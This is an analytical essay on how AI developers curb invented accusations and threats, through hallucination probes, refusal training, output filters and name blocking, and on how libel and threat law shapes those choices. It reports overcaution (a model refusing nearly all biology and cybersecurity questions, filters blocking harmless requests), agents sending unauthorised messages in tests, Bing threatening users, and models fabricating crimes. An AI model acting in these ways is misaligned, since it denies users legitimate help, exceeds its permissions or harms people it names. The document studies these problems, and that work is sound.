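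A company can record these signals, whatever they are. An employee who reads in a log that the sentence about Keller scored 0.95 for probable fabrication can have serious doubts about it in the ordinary sense.

### Training a model to hold back

To train a model to admit ignorance, a developer collects questions that it tends to get wrong, has people or another model grade its answers, and adjusts it so that accurate answers and honest admissions become more likely than guesses. Recent models make far fewer mistakes than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier default model in ChatGPT, on three sets of difficult prompts:

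- questions that depend heavily on facts;
- conversations in which users had reported a factual error;
- medical, legal and financial questions.

A grading model with web access found roughly 60 percent fewer false claims in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on all three. OpenAI chose prompts likely to cause errors, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. Earlier models had also improved. *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites press reports of OpenAI's own figures, which put the hallucination rate at 16.8 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 10.9 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

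A model that makes fewer errors overall may not be better at admitting what it doesn't know. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without web access, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. In a net score, a correct answer offsets an incorrect one. That is reasonable for a quiz, but an extra correct answer about someone else doesn't help Keller.

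A developer can also use a model's internal signals as a training tool. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma-3-12B, one of Google's open models, in four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates which of them the model has invented.
2. The system shows the model each suspicious claim and asks it to keep, retract or correct it.
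3. Further probes grade the retraction or correction, which is about 90 times cheaper than having a large model with web search do so.
4. Training makes the responses with high grades more likely.

The complete system was 58 percent less likely to hallucinate than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself inventing less. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing its answer, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections fixing the claims they addressed. Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the monitoring probes running, so someone who downloads only the improved version of an open model would get a small part of the protection.

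### Checking an accusation before anyone reads it

Training lowers the number of invented accusations, but some will remain, and a developer can try to catch them with software that looks for sentences accusing a person of something. The software then searches the web or a database of court records, compares the accusation with what it finds, and shows, rewrites or withholds the sentence. Giving the model search results without making the comparison isn't enough. Google's overviews about Wolf River and the Munich publisher had links beside them, but the linked pages didn't support the accusations.

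Obeso and colleagues tested how well a model can make the comparison. They paraphrased passages from Wikipedia, planted 904 errors in 100 of them, and gave the results to Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. It found 729 of the errors, or 80.6 percent, and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged details.

The table applies the rates from the two tests to the earlier example of a chatbot that makes 50 accusations, 20 true and 30 invented. The results are for a company that withholds every accusation the check flags.

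| Check | Invented accusations still shown | True accusations still shown | Share of shown accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Probe on internal activity | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| Model with web search | 6 | 17 | 26% |

Either check would be a large improvement, but the chatbot would still be too unreliable to trust about criminal records. Either would also remove two or three true accusations, perhaps including one about a dishonest contractor.

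The real figures could be better, since Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025 and current models are considerably more capable. They could also be worse, because Wikipedia covers subjects that people have written about, whereas a search for Keller may find nothing. In preparing their data, Obeso and colleagues treated a detail with insufficient evidence as if it were invented. This seems like the right default for accusations of crime, since silence does Keller no harm. However, it would also suppress a true report of a conviction if the only record of it was on paper in a courthouse.

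A more serious limitation is that the probes look for invented items, such as a person, date or case that doesn't exist, and many false accusations contain none. Martin Keller exists and so do fraud convictions, but the connection between them is false. The same is true of Jeffery Battle and the eighteen-year sentence. Obeso and colleagues call these errors relational and acknowledge that their method isn't designed to catch them, though their labels sometimes covered a whole phrase when the mistake was in the connection. The 70 percent figure therefore probably overstates how well the probe in the table would detect false accusations.

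The team also tried stopping an answer as soon as the probe's score became too high and replying "I don't know" instead. Without this check, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 percent of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. The check made its remaining answers more reliable, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers considered that impractical for a general chatbot. The loss might be acceptable if the check applied only to accusations, because a user who gets no answer about her neighbour's criminal record could still use the chatbot for other things.

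### Recognising threats

Threats were an early problem for chatbots. Henderson and colleagues cite a February 2023 *Time* report that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was threatening its users. A developer can train a model not to write threats and to refuse requests for help frightening a real person. This training doesn't require checking any facts, because graders can judge the model's responses from the conversation alone.

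OpenAI tests this kind of training, with its filters switched off, on difficult conversations based on real ones that earlier models handled badly. The score is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's policies. For "violent illicit behavior", a category that is presumably much broader than threats, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.959, compared with 0.901 for the older GPT-5.3 Instant. About four in a hundred of Sol's responses to these hard cases still broke OpenAI's policies. The model's immediate predecessor scored 0.967, a difference too small to mean much.

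Threats are harder to prevent when the danger is clear only from the whole conversation. Neil might ask for a firm letter about a debt, mention a week later that Amin lives alone, and then ask for something that will really scare her. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of such conversations about violence and self-harm, in which the model should notice the signs and try to calm things down. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models and also tests a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations.

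Such training can make a model refuse harmless requests, such as writing a ransom note for a novel. Developers' own tests suggest that models can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models and was more helpful with legitimate ones, with fewer judgmental caveats.

Anthropic's results are more mixed. In June 2026, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much better than its predecessor at refusing malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests, but also refused more harmless ones. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 rarely gave harmful responses and had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model. In September, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests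 somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Companies grade these tests themselves and decide which requests count as harmless, and a novelist might grade them differently.

An output filter gives developers a second chance to catch a threat if the model writes one. The filter is usually a smaller model that estimates whether the text belongs to a forbidden category. Filtering is difficult because real threats are so rare. If a chatbot gives a billion replies a day and about a hundred contain a convincing threat, a filter that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 10,000 would block 100,000 harmless replies a day to catch at most those hundred threats.

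Filters for other dangers can block many harmless requests when they are set cautiously. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless cybersecurity work, because the company has chosen a wide safety margin. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, on DeepLearning.AI, reports two outside evaluators' tests of an earlier version, Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that a weaker model took over on roughly 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology and cybersecurity. A company might accept this much blocking to keep people from building weapons, but it would be less willing to block nearly every crime novel to prevent some threatening emails.

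Threats are probably easiest to filter when an agent is about to send them. If Neil's agent is about to email "I will hurt you" to Amin, the software can check the sender, the recipient and the earlier messages about a debt, whereas a filter on a chat window can't determine what the user will do with a menacing paragraph. The software can also hold the email until Neil approves it. OpenAI's confirmation policy similarly requires its agents to get the user's approval before they send certain communications or make purchases.

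OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol sent unauthorised messages in 12.9 percent of the relevant tests without the policy and 8.4 percent with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 1.7 and 1.4 percent. The newer model's training thus made much more difference than the written policy did. The tests counted unauthorised messages, not threats, so they don't measure how often an agent would frighten anyone.

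### Blocking a name

When someone complains about a falsehood, the developer's quickest response is to block the person's name. Software checks the model's text against a list of names and stops the answer if one appears. Unlike a probe or a trained refusal, this filter works the same way every time, and it requires no judgement about what is true.

Blocking a person's name also blocks true and harmless statements about them. If a developer blocked "Martin Keller", the filter would remove a false accusation against him, but also his business listing, any true report that he had won a prize, and statements about other people with the same name. The block could still fail to protect him, because an answer can identify him by his address or job, and libel law requires only that readers understand who is meant.

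Press reports in late 2024 described ChatGPT breaking off its answers at a few names. One was "David Mayer", a name many people share, and another reportedly belonged to Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had threatened to sue. Blocking Hood's name keeps the chatbot from falsely calling him guilty of bribery, but also from reporting that he exposed the bribery.

A company can go further and withdraw the model. In late 2025, Google reportedly removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after a US senator complained that the model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Withdrawal stops all of the model's answers on that site, both false and useful, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

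### Removing a fact from a trained model

An invented accusation is hard to delete from a model because it usually isn't stored there as a fact. The model generates it from a name, a type of question and the kind of answer that tends to follow. To remove it, a developer can continue training the model on examples in which it declines to make the accusation or gives the correct information, or can try to find and alter the internal values that produce it. Deletion makes more sense when the training text contained the accusation, for instance in a malicious blog post, because the developer then has something to remove.

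Training a model further on true information can increase its hallucinations. In a 2024 study cited by Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found that further training on new information at first reduced hallucinations but later increased them. Developers can also remove personal information from the training text beforehand, as OpenAI does to some extent. This protects privacy and may keep out some old accusations, but it leaves the model with less information about people like Keller. It therefore helps prevent invented claims only if the model then responds that it lacks the information.

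Researchers have also had little success using a probe's warning to correct an answer directly. Roy and colleagues tried to push each model's internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with truth. They tried six strengths on seven models, and no wrong answer became right. The probe may have found something that accompanies errors without causing them. But they changed the activity at only one point in each model, so a broader intervention might work better.

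A developer can at least test whether a model still repeats an error after someone has reported it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured whether the new answer contained any error and, separately, whether it repeated the reported one. Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the reported error. Whether a reported error recurs is almost exactly what Keene has been asking about Google's summaries since his first complaint. A company could run the same test for each person who sends it a letter, using many different wordings of the prompt.

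### What developers' published rules cover

Developers' published rules and tests are much more specific about violence than about reputation. OpenAI reports eight categories of disallowed content for GPT-5.6, including violent wrongdoing, extremism and hate, but none for false claims about real people. An invented conviction would count toward the same total of factual errors as a wrong date for a battle. The 60 percent reduction in errors could therefore include a large fall in false accusations, or hardly any. In 2023, The Volokh Conspiracy complained that GPT-4's safety report never mentioned libel, and that criticism still has some merit.

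According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's rules on honesty include one against vague or heavily hedged answers that serve only to avoid controversy. This rule works well for questions about a politician whose conviction made the front pages. It doesn't require a confident answer about Keller, because a model that has no information about him isn't avoiding controversy by saying so. But training has to teach the difference between evasion and ignorance, and a test that mixes famous people with private ones could hide a failure to do so. Developers could publish separate results for private people, showing how often a model invents crimes and how often it withholds true convictions.

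## What would each legal standard require of filters and refusals?

A developer can learn which safeguards it needs by testing how often its model invents crimes about private people, but the results can also become evidence against the developer. The legal standard determines whether the developer's lawyers would welcome such tests and whether the developer needs a filter at all.

### Ten million answers a day: an invented example

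The figures in this example are invented. A chatbot gives 10 million answers a day about named people, and 0.1 percent of them (10,000) contain a false accusation. An output filter would stop 90 percent of these (9,000), but it would also wrongly block 2 percent of the other 9.99 million answers (199,800). If a false accusation does $500 of harm on average, the filter prevents $4.5 million of harm a day, or about $22.50 for each wrongly blocked answer. Leaving aside the expense of running it, the filter is worth having if a wrongly blocked answer costs the user and the company less than that combined.

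| Standard | Does the developer need the filter? | Does it pay for the 1,000 accusations that remain? |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | No, unless it set out to harm people | No |
| **Recklessness or actual malice** | Not for accusations that nobody there knows about | Only if staff knew or seriously doubted a particular accusation, usually after a complaint |
| **Negligence** | Yes, if a wrongly blocked answer costs less than about $22.50 | No, if no further precaution was worth its cost |
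| **Pure reasonable-recipient test** | It has no duty to filter, but filtering reduces what it pays | Yes, for those that a reasonable reader would take as fact |
| **Strict liability** | It has no duty to filter, but filtering reduces what it pays | Yes, for all of them: $500,000 a day |

### Purpose

Under a purpose standard, Keller would have to prove that the developer wanted its model to defame people. A developer would not need a filter or refusal training, as long as it didn't design its product to smear or frighten anyone. The law would give companies no reason to block lawful answers, though they would still block some text to keep their customers.

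The developer would want to keep records of its system instructions, its training goals and the reasons for them, because it could use them to answer a claim like Starbuck's that Google had engineered a bias against him. It could also measure its error rate without much worry, since expecting errors is different from wanting them. Critics' frequent complaint that subjective standards discourage companies from testing applies to the knowledge and recklessness standards.

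Ayres and Balkin note that the *Restatement* treats people who know that a result is substantially certain as if they had desired it. A company that expects 10,000 false accusations tomorrow is certain enough about the total to meet this test, even though it doesn't know that one of them will concern Keller. A legislature that wanted a true purpose standard would have to exclude this reasoning.

### Recklessness, actual malice and the advantage of not looking

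A developer facing an actual-malice standard can leave the filter out, but it needs a way to receive complaints, someone to check them, and a way to block accusations that turn out to be false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* sketches such a system. After the model writes an answer, software compares it with a table of assertions the company knows are false. The company writes the code once and adds an entry after each valid complaint, without retraining the model.

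Like any block, it would miss some versions of the accusation and stop some innocent mentions of the person. Volokh thinks reasonable steps should be enough, and that a company that says such blocking is impossible should have to prove it. He doubts that a company that can build a model that does nearly as well on the bar exam as the top tenth of candidates would be unable to detect a person's name next to an embezzlement conviction. Some users might trick their way past the block, but they would probably know the result was unreliable.

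The equivalent for threats is a procedure for stopping a conversation or an agent once staff learn that it is producing threats against someone. Neither procedure requires the model to refuse whole subjects.

The company would want to record each complaint, what an employee found, and when the block took effect. Such a record helps a company that acted in good faith. Without one, the company's silence could hurt it, because Adams counts a refusal to retract, or to acknowledge a suspected error, as possible evidence of actual malice. The company would be less keen to keep test results showing that most of its model's accusations against private people are false. It might also prefer not to store a high fabrication score next to an answer it showed anyway.

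Henderson and colleagues warn that developers might protect themselves "by not inquiring into what their model says or why." Correcting a model creates a similar problem. When employees write training examples to stop a particular kind of falsehood, they reduce the harm but also create evidence that the company knew about it, so the most careful developers could end up with the most evidence against them.

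The usual reply is that courts don't let defendants benefit from deliberate ignorance. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), nobody at a newspaper had listened to tapes that might have cleared the man it accused, and the Supreme Court held that purposeful avoidance of the truth could support a finding of actual malice. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 California decision about a congressional candidate who kept saying her opponent had been dishonourably discharged after he had shown her an official document that contradicted this. The court allowed the inference that she had been wilfully blind.

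In both cases, however, the defendant had ignored evidence about a particular accusation. A developer that never tests its model on private people hasn't ignored anything so specific. In copyright cases, courts have also been unwilling to treat a video site's awareness of a large risk of infringement as knowledge of specific infringements. So the reply is rather weak until somebody has complained, when it becomes strong.

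Henderson and colleagues suggest using a lesser-known part of Section 230 that protects companies when they remove objectionable material in good faith. They would read it so that an honest attempt to remove falsehoods can never increase a developer's liability. They acknowledge that a court might not apply the provision to text that the company's own model wrote. A legislature could instead forbid plaintiffs to use a company's safety tests as proof of what it knew. That would encourage testing, but a senator with a good case might lose her only evidence of what the company knew.

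Notice rules give developers a reason to run a proper complaints desk, at modest expense. Suppose 50 people complain about the chatbot each day, an employee needs an hour to check each complaint, and 10 of the complaints are right. Seven employees could do the work. But blocking every statement that drew a complaint would be even cheaper, and it would remove 40 true statements a day. Henderson and colleagues point out that people have abused the copyright takedown system in this way.

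Volokh's version is less open to abuse, because he leans against requiring the company to investigate when its model has accurately reported a credible source's allegation and the subject simply disputes it. He compares the AI company to a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book once it learns what the book contains. The comparison seems generous to the company because, unlike a bookshop, it built the system that wrote the text.

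A developer could also benefit from making it hard to complain, as when Google turned away the Munich publisher's email. Courts could remove this advantage by treating a clear letter to any of the company's published addresses as notice. But even an excellent complaints desk helps only people who complain, and in the example, 10,000 people a day would have reason to complain if there were no filter.

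### Negligence and the second filter

Suppose each wrongly blocked answer costs the user and the developer a total of $5. The filter then costs about $1 million a day in lost answers and prevents $4.5 million of harm, so leaving it out would be negligent under the Hand formula.

Suppose the developer could add a second filter that would catch half of the 1,000 remaining accusations but wrongly block another 1 percent of the harmless answers. Each day, it would prevent $250,000 of harm and cost about $490,000. Under the negligence standard, a careful developer could leave it out and would owe nothing to the people the first filter failed to protect. The standard's least attractive feature is that Keller, if he is one of them, would bear his own loss, which is just as large as if there had been no filter.

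The first filter is also crude, blocking about 22 harmless answers for every false accusation it stops. Keller's lawyers and the developer's would both have reason to look for a better one. Suppose that only 100,000 of the 10 million answers accuse anybody, 90,000 of them truthfully. A filter that ran only on these and blocked as many as 15 percent of the true accusations would lose 13,500 answers instead of 199,800. If it still caught 9,000 false accusations, it would be worth having as long as each lost answer cost less than about $333. But the lost answers would be more valuable, because they would all be true reports of misconduct, which a parent choosing a babysitter might badly need.

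A developer could prevent some defamatory output by training its model to say it has no information when someone asks about an unknown person's criminal record. The developer would have to test for both invented convictions and unnecessary refusals, because a model that always refuses would get a perfect score on a test that counts only invented convictions.

If the developer had no filter, Keller would still have to prove that one would have stopped the sentence about him. He can do so easily if available filters catch 90 percent of false accusations. It is much harder if the only precaution the developer neglected would have caught 40 percent, because it would probably have missed the sentence. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant's carelessness raised the chance of the kind of accident that happened. He is writing mainly about physical injuries,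 but the reasoning applies just as well to a missing filter.

A developer might take every available precaution and still have a product that does more harm than good. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that the developer would not be liable for negligence in such cases because it took every precaution it could. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On that reasoning, a developer could be negligent for offering an instant criminal-record check at all, whatever filters it had installed. Judges would probably hesitate to reach the same conclusion about a general chatbot, because most of its answers are useful.

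The most useful records show what the company tested, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that such evidence would help the company in any negligence case, even if it decided against the alternatives. But Ramakrishnan warns that the same file "creates attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys", who can use it to prove that the company knew of the risk and to ask for punitive damages. So companies have an incentive not to look for risks under an objective standard too, but it is weaker because careful testing may win the case.

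### Warnings and the reasonable reader

If the law dropped the fault requirement, liability would depend only on how a reasonable person would understand the words. For threats, this would be harsher than the rule Justice Barrett defended, since she would still have acquitted a courier who unknowingly delivered a threat in a sealed envelope. For libel, Keller would have to show that the accusation was false and that a reasonable reader would have taken it as fact.

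A developer could protect itself most easily by changing how readers understand the text. It could label answers as unverified, separate fiction from information, and mark an agent's emails as machine-written. It would also want favourable surveys of what readers believed and a record of exactly what each reader saw, which Adams could not determine in Starbuck's case. Lawful text would be most at risk if someone could misread it, such as unlabelled parody, a fictional crime scene set on a real street, or a summary that quotes a threat to condemn it.

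Companies already rely on their disclaimers in court, which this standard would encourage. Google did so before a federal judge in Illinois, as Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports. Henderson and colleagues expect developers to put more effort into boilerplate warnings than into accuracy even under a negligence standard.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* presents a more sympathetic version of the argument, in which a chatbot's answer is a tentative start to the user's own research. The law protects people who report a suspected crime to the police, even if they turn out to be wrong, because the police will investigate. Chatbots might deserve similar protection if users investigated their answers.

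Volokh appreciates the argument but rejects it because many users stop at the first answer. In his example, a patient looking for a doctor reads in a search summary that Dr. Jane Schmane committed malpractice. The patient has little reason to check, since there are plenty of other doctors. Each patient loses almost nothing by choosing someone else, but together they could ruin her practice. Volokh adds that the protected settings usually have safeguards that a chat window lacks, such as punishment for deliberate lies and a hearing at which the accused can reply.

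A better reply to the worry about boilerplate is that courts could judge a warning by its effect on readers. Suppose a warning leads one reader in five to disregard a false accusation, so that the average harm falls from $500 to $400. The filter would still prevent $3.6 million of harm a day, and it would be worth having if a wrongly blocked answer cost less than about $18. A court that accepted the warning as a complete defence would give up most of the available protection.

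### Strict liability and silence about people

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the 1,000 accusations that get through, which comes to $500,000 a day if every victim claims. In the United States, *Gertz* would bar such a rule unless courts decide that the decision doesn't protect model output.

Whether the developer would also install the second filter depends on who bears the loss when the filter blocks a harmless answer. Suppose the developer loses only $1 of the $5 and users lose the rest. The filter then costs the developer about $98,000 a day and saves it $250,000 in damages, so the developer will install it. But the developer and users together lose $490,000 to prevent $250,000 of harm.

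The developer may go further and have the model refuse whole subjects. Suppose that, with the first filter running, 800 of the 1,000 remaining accusations come from 100,000 answers about the criminal records of private people. These answers earn the developer about $100,000 a day and cost it $400,000 in damages. The developer will train the model to refuse such questions, even though the answers are worth about $500,000 to the company and its users together, more than the damages. Henderson and colleagues fear that broad liability would lead to systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all. Students might lose accurate accounts of historical wrongdoing, and a system could conceal the truth about a sexual predator.

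Total silence seems unlikely, because in this example the other 9.9 million answers bring in far more than they cost. A competitor with a more accurate model could also profitably answer questions that others refuse. No chatbot company seems to have left England or Canada over their nearly strict liability rules. Refusing only negative answers would not remove all risk, since even praise can create liability. In a California case that Henderson and colleagues cite, a school district faced liability for carelessly praising a principal who was a sexual predator. The main danger is selective silence about private people, because errors about them are common and each answer earns very little.

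Under strict liability, care would be no defence, so a developer would have less use for records of it, though evidence of bad conduct could still increase an award. Logs would hurt the developer if they were the only proof that the model wrote the accusation. Ramakrishnan argues that evidence that a product causes harm is even more costly to a company under strict liability than under negligence. Strict liability also gives plaintiffs less reason to investigate how the company made its decisions, so the public may learn less about them.

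Even with the first filter, 1,000 claims a day at $500 each would come to $182.5 million a year. A start-up with $100 million would go bankrupt with or without the filter, so the prospect of damages would give it little reason to install one. Under negligence, installing the filter could save it from bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan makes this point about catastrophic accidents, but it also applies to a large enough number of small libels.

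These calculations unrealistically assume that every victim sues, when people like Keller may never find out. If the developer loses $1 for each wrongly blocked answer, the first filter costs it $199,800 a day. The filter saves that much in damages only if at least 4.4 percent of victims sue. Below that rate, a company that cared only about money would leave the filter out under both strict liability and negligence, unless punitive damages, bad publicity or a regulator gave it enough additional reason to include it.

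### A menacing letter for a novelist, a reporter and a stalker

Whether a filter should block a threat often depends on what somebody will do with the text. In another invented example, three people ask a chatbot for a letter in which a man tells his former wife that he knows where she lives and that she will regret leaving. A novelist wants it for a chapter she has pasted into the chat. A reporter wants to show readers what stalking victims receive. A stalker gives Ruth Amin's full name and street, mentions that she has blocked his number, and asks for something that will terrify her.

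One filter examines only the finished letter, while another examines the whole conversation for evidence of the user's purpose.

| Request | Filter keyed to the text | Filter keyed to evident purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The novelist's | Blocked | Allowed |
| The reporter's | Blocked | Allowed, perhaps with an invented name and address |
| The stalker's | Blocked | Blocked |
| The stalker's, if he poses as a novelist | Blocked | Probably allowed |

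Suppose that 1,000 people ask for such letters and 10 of them are stalkers. The text filter blocks 90 percent of the letters, 9 from stalkers and 891 lawful ones. The purpose filter blocks 6 letters from stalkers and about 20 lawful ones. It misses the other 4 stalkers because they hide what they are doing. The text filter therefore blocks letters from 3 more stalkers, but also blocks about 870 more lawful letters.

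Those three refusals may not achieve much. A man who wants to frighten Amin can write "I know where you live" without help. The chatbot adds more to the danger if it finds her address, works out when she is alone, or translates the letter into a language he can't write. A careful developer would probably spend more effort on requests for that kind of help than on the wording of the letter.

Under a purpose or recklessness standard, the developer needs neither filter as long as its staff know nothing about the three users. But if the software sends the stalker's conversation to an employee and she reads it, she knows what he wants, and the company would be unwise to let the chatbot finish his letter. Under negligence, the purpose filter is the more reasonable choice on these figures. Some companies already have rules based on the user's purpose for prompts that could harm reputations. Ayres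 and Balkin quote one under which ChatGPT should not respond to prompts "intended to defame or harm someone's reputation."

A pure reasonable-recipient test should in principle protect the novelist, because nobody who reads the letter in a novel will think the author is threatening her. But the developer can't know who will read it. If the developer were liable whenever a recipient was reasonably frightened, or whenever a letter caused harm, it would be tempted to use the text filter and turn the novelist away.

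The table leaves out the purpose filter's intrusion on privacy. This filter has to analyse private conversations, perhaps over several weeks, and an employee may read the novelist's unpublished chapter, whereas the text filter needs only the letter. The purpose filter's records could help to convict the stalker, but they would also contain a good deal about people who had done nothing wrong. Developers could reduce the intrusion by storing only conversations that contain a real name, an address or some other sign of an actual target.

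### Combining the standards

American libel law already mixes standards, since private plaintiffs usually need to prove only negligence while public figures must prove actual malice. According to a Jotwell review of Volokh's work, if a public figure can win after alerting the company to a falsehood, a private person certainly can.

Henderson and colleagues would replace this arrangement for AI. They are troubled that a state-of-mind requirement might exempt companies from most libel claims. Under their proposal, a company would be liable for false speech only if it had not designed its system with standard practices for reducing that risk. Following an agreed set of best practices would give a company a safe harbour from liability. Those practices might include not relying on a purely generative model for a search engine that claims to identify things on the internet, and acting on complaints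 about persistent errors. For public figures, *Sullivan* is as much an obstacle to this proposal as to Ayres and Balkin's.

Ayres and Balkin suggest a similar safe harbour for copyright. To qualify, a company would have to install reasonable filters on prompts and answers, keep them up to date, and remove material when the copyright owner asks. They also mention a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that would have made people strictly liable for certain violations of securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Under a similar libel rule, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable steps, so Keller would not need to find an expert to explain what was missing. Such a rule might also conflict with *Gertz*.

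The law could also impose design duties on every developer but allow damages only after notice. In the example, a regulator could fine a company that left out the first filter. If 10 of the 1,000 people whom the filter missed then complained, the company would owe them damages only if the model repeated the accusation. Developers would have a strong reason to prevent errors but little reason to make their models refuse questions about private people, because they would not owe damages for an honest first mistake.

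If Keller lost his job over the first accusation, he would get nothing under this rule, even from a developer that had ignored the duty to filter, which seems indefensible. A legislature could fix this by dropping the notice requirement when the company has breached its design duties. A careless developer would then pay for first accusations that a proper filter would have stopped, while a careful one would pay only for repetitions. For private people, this would be close to ordinary negligence, but with clearer duties and a regulator who could act for victims who never learn of the accusation.

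German law requires fault for damages but not for an order to stop. Some American judges will also forbid a defendant to repeat a statement, but only after a trial has established that it is defamatory.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes most rules written specifically for new technology. He argues that large companies tend to shape such rules to suit themselves, that legislators can't predict how the technology will develop, and that agencies find outdated rules hard to change. He would rely on general principles that courts adapt case by case.

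This is a good objection to a statute that lists specific filters. A list from 2023 might have required software to check quotation marks, and would not have helped Wolf River. Large developers might also welcome a list that their smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply with. The objection is weaker against a duty to test for false accusations and publish the results, because that duty doesn't prescribe a technique. Case-by-case law has its own bias, since judges see only the victims who find out about the accusation and can pay a lawyer. It also leaves in place developers' reasons not to test, which are why Ramakrishnan calls for regulation.

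### Who has the duty after a download?

A developer can't control copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so most of what it can do comes before release. It can choose training data carefully, train the model to respond that it lacks information about private people, test the model, publish the results, and include an output filter. After a complaint, it can warn the people who run the current version.

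The operator of a copy then has the duties that require seeing the answers. Suppose the firm that sells landlords a chatbot for checking tenants downloads an open model and trains it to stop replying "I don't know". Because the firm removed that safeguard, chose a risky use and sends the answers to landlords, it should have to install a filter and respond to complaints. The developer might share the blame if it could have foreseen that use and the safeguard was unusually easy to remove.

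Product liability is hard to apply to free models. It covers commercial sellers and distributors, and Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly doesn't cover a developer that gives its model away for no commercial reason. If courts extended it to these free models, too many people might be liable, because everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who builds a free model into an application and puts it online. It seems unfair to hold the hobbyist responsible for a hidden flaw in the model. Under negligence, a court can ask what the developer and the hobbyist could each reasonably have done. The hobbyist can't retrain the model, but can switch the application off after Keller complains in writing.

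An open release may also make a developer harder to sue. In Ramakrishnan's example, the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, they might be able to prove it from the developer's logs. A company that worried only about lawsuits might therefore choose the riskier form of release. Under negligence, it also risks a jury finding the release itself careless, but under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage of leaving no evidence.

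In libel cases, the missing logs protect the operator less than they protect the developer. If a website publishes the accusation against Keller, he can sue whoever runs the site without knowing which model wrote it. But if his neighbour runs the model on her own laptop, no company has a copy of the answer, and it may be lost when she closes the window.
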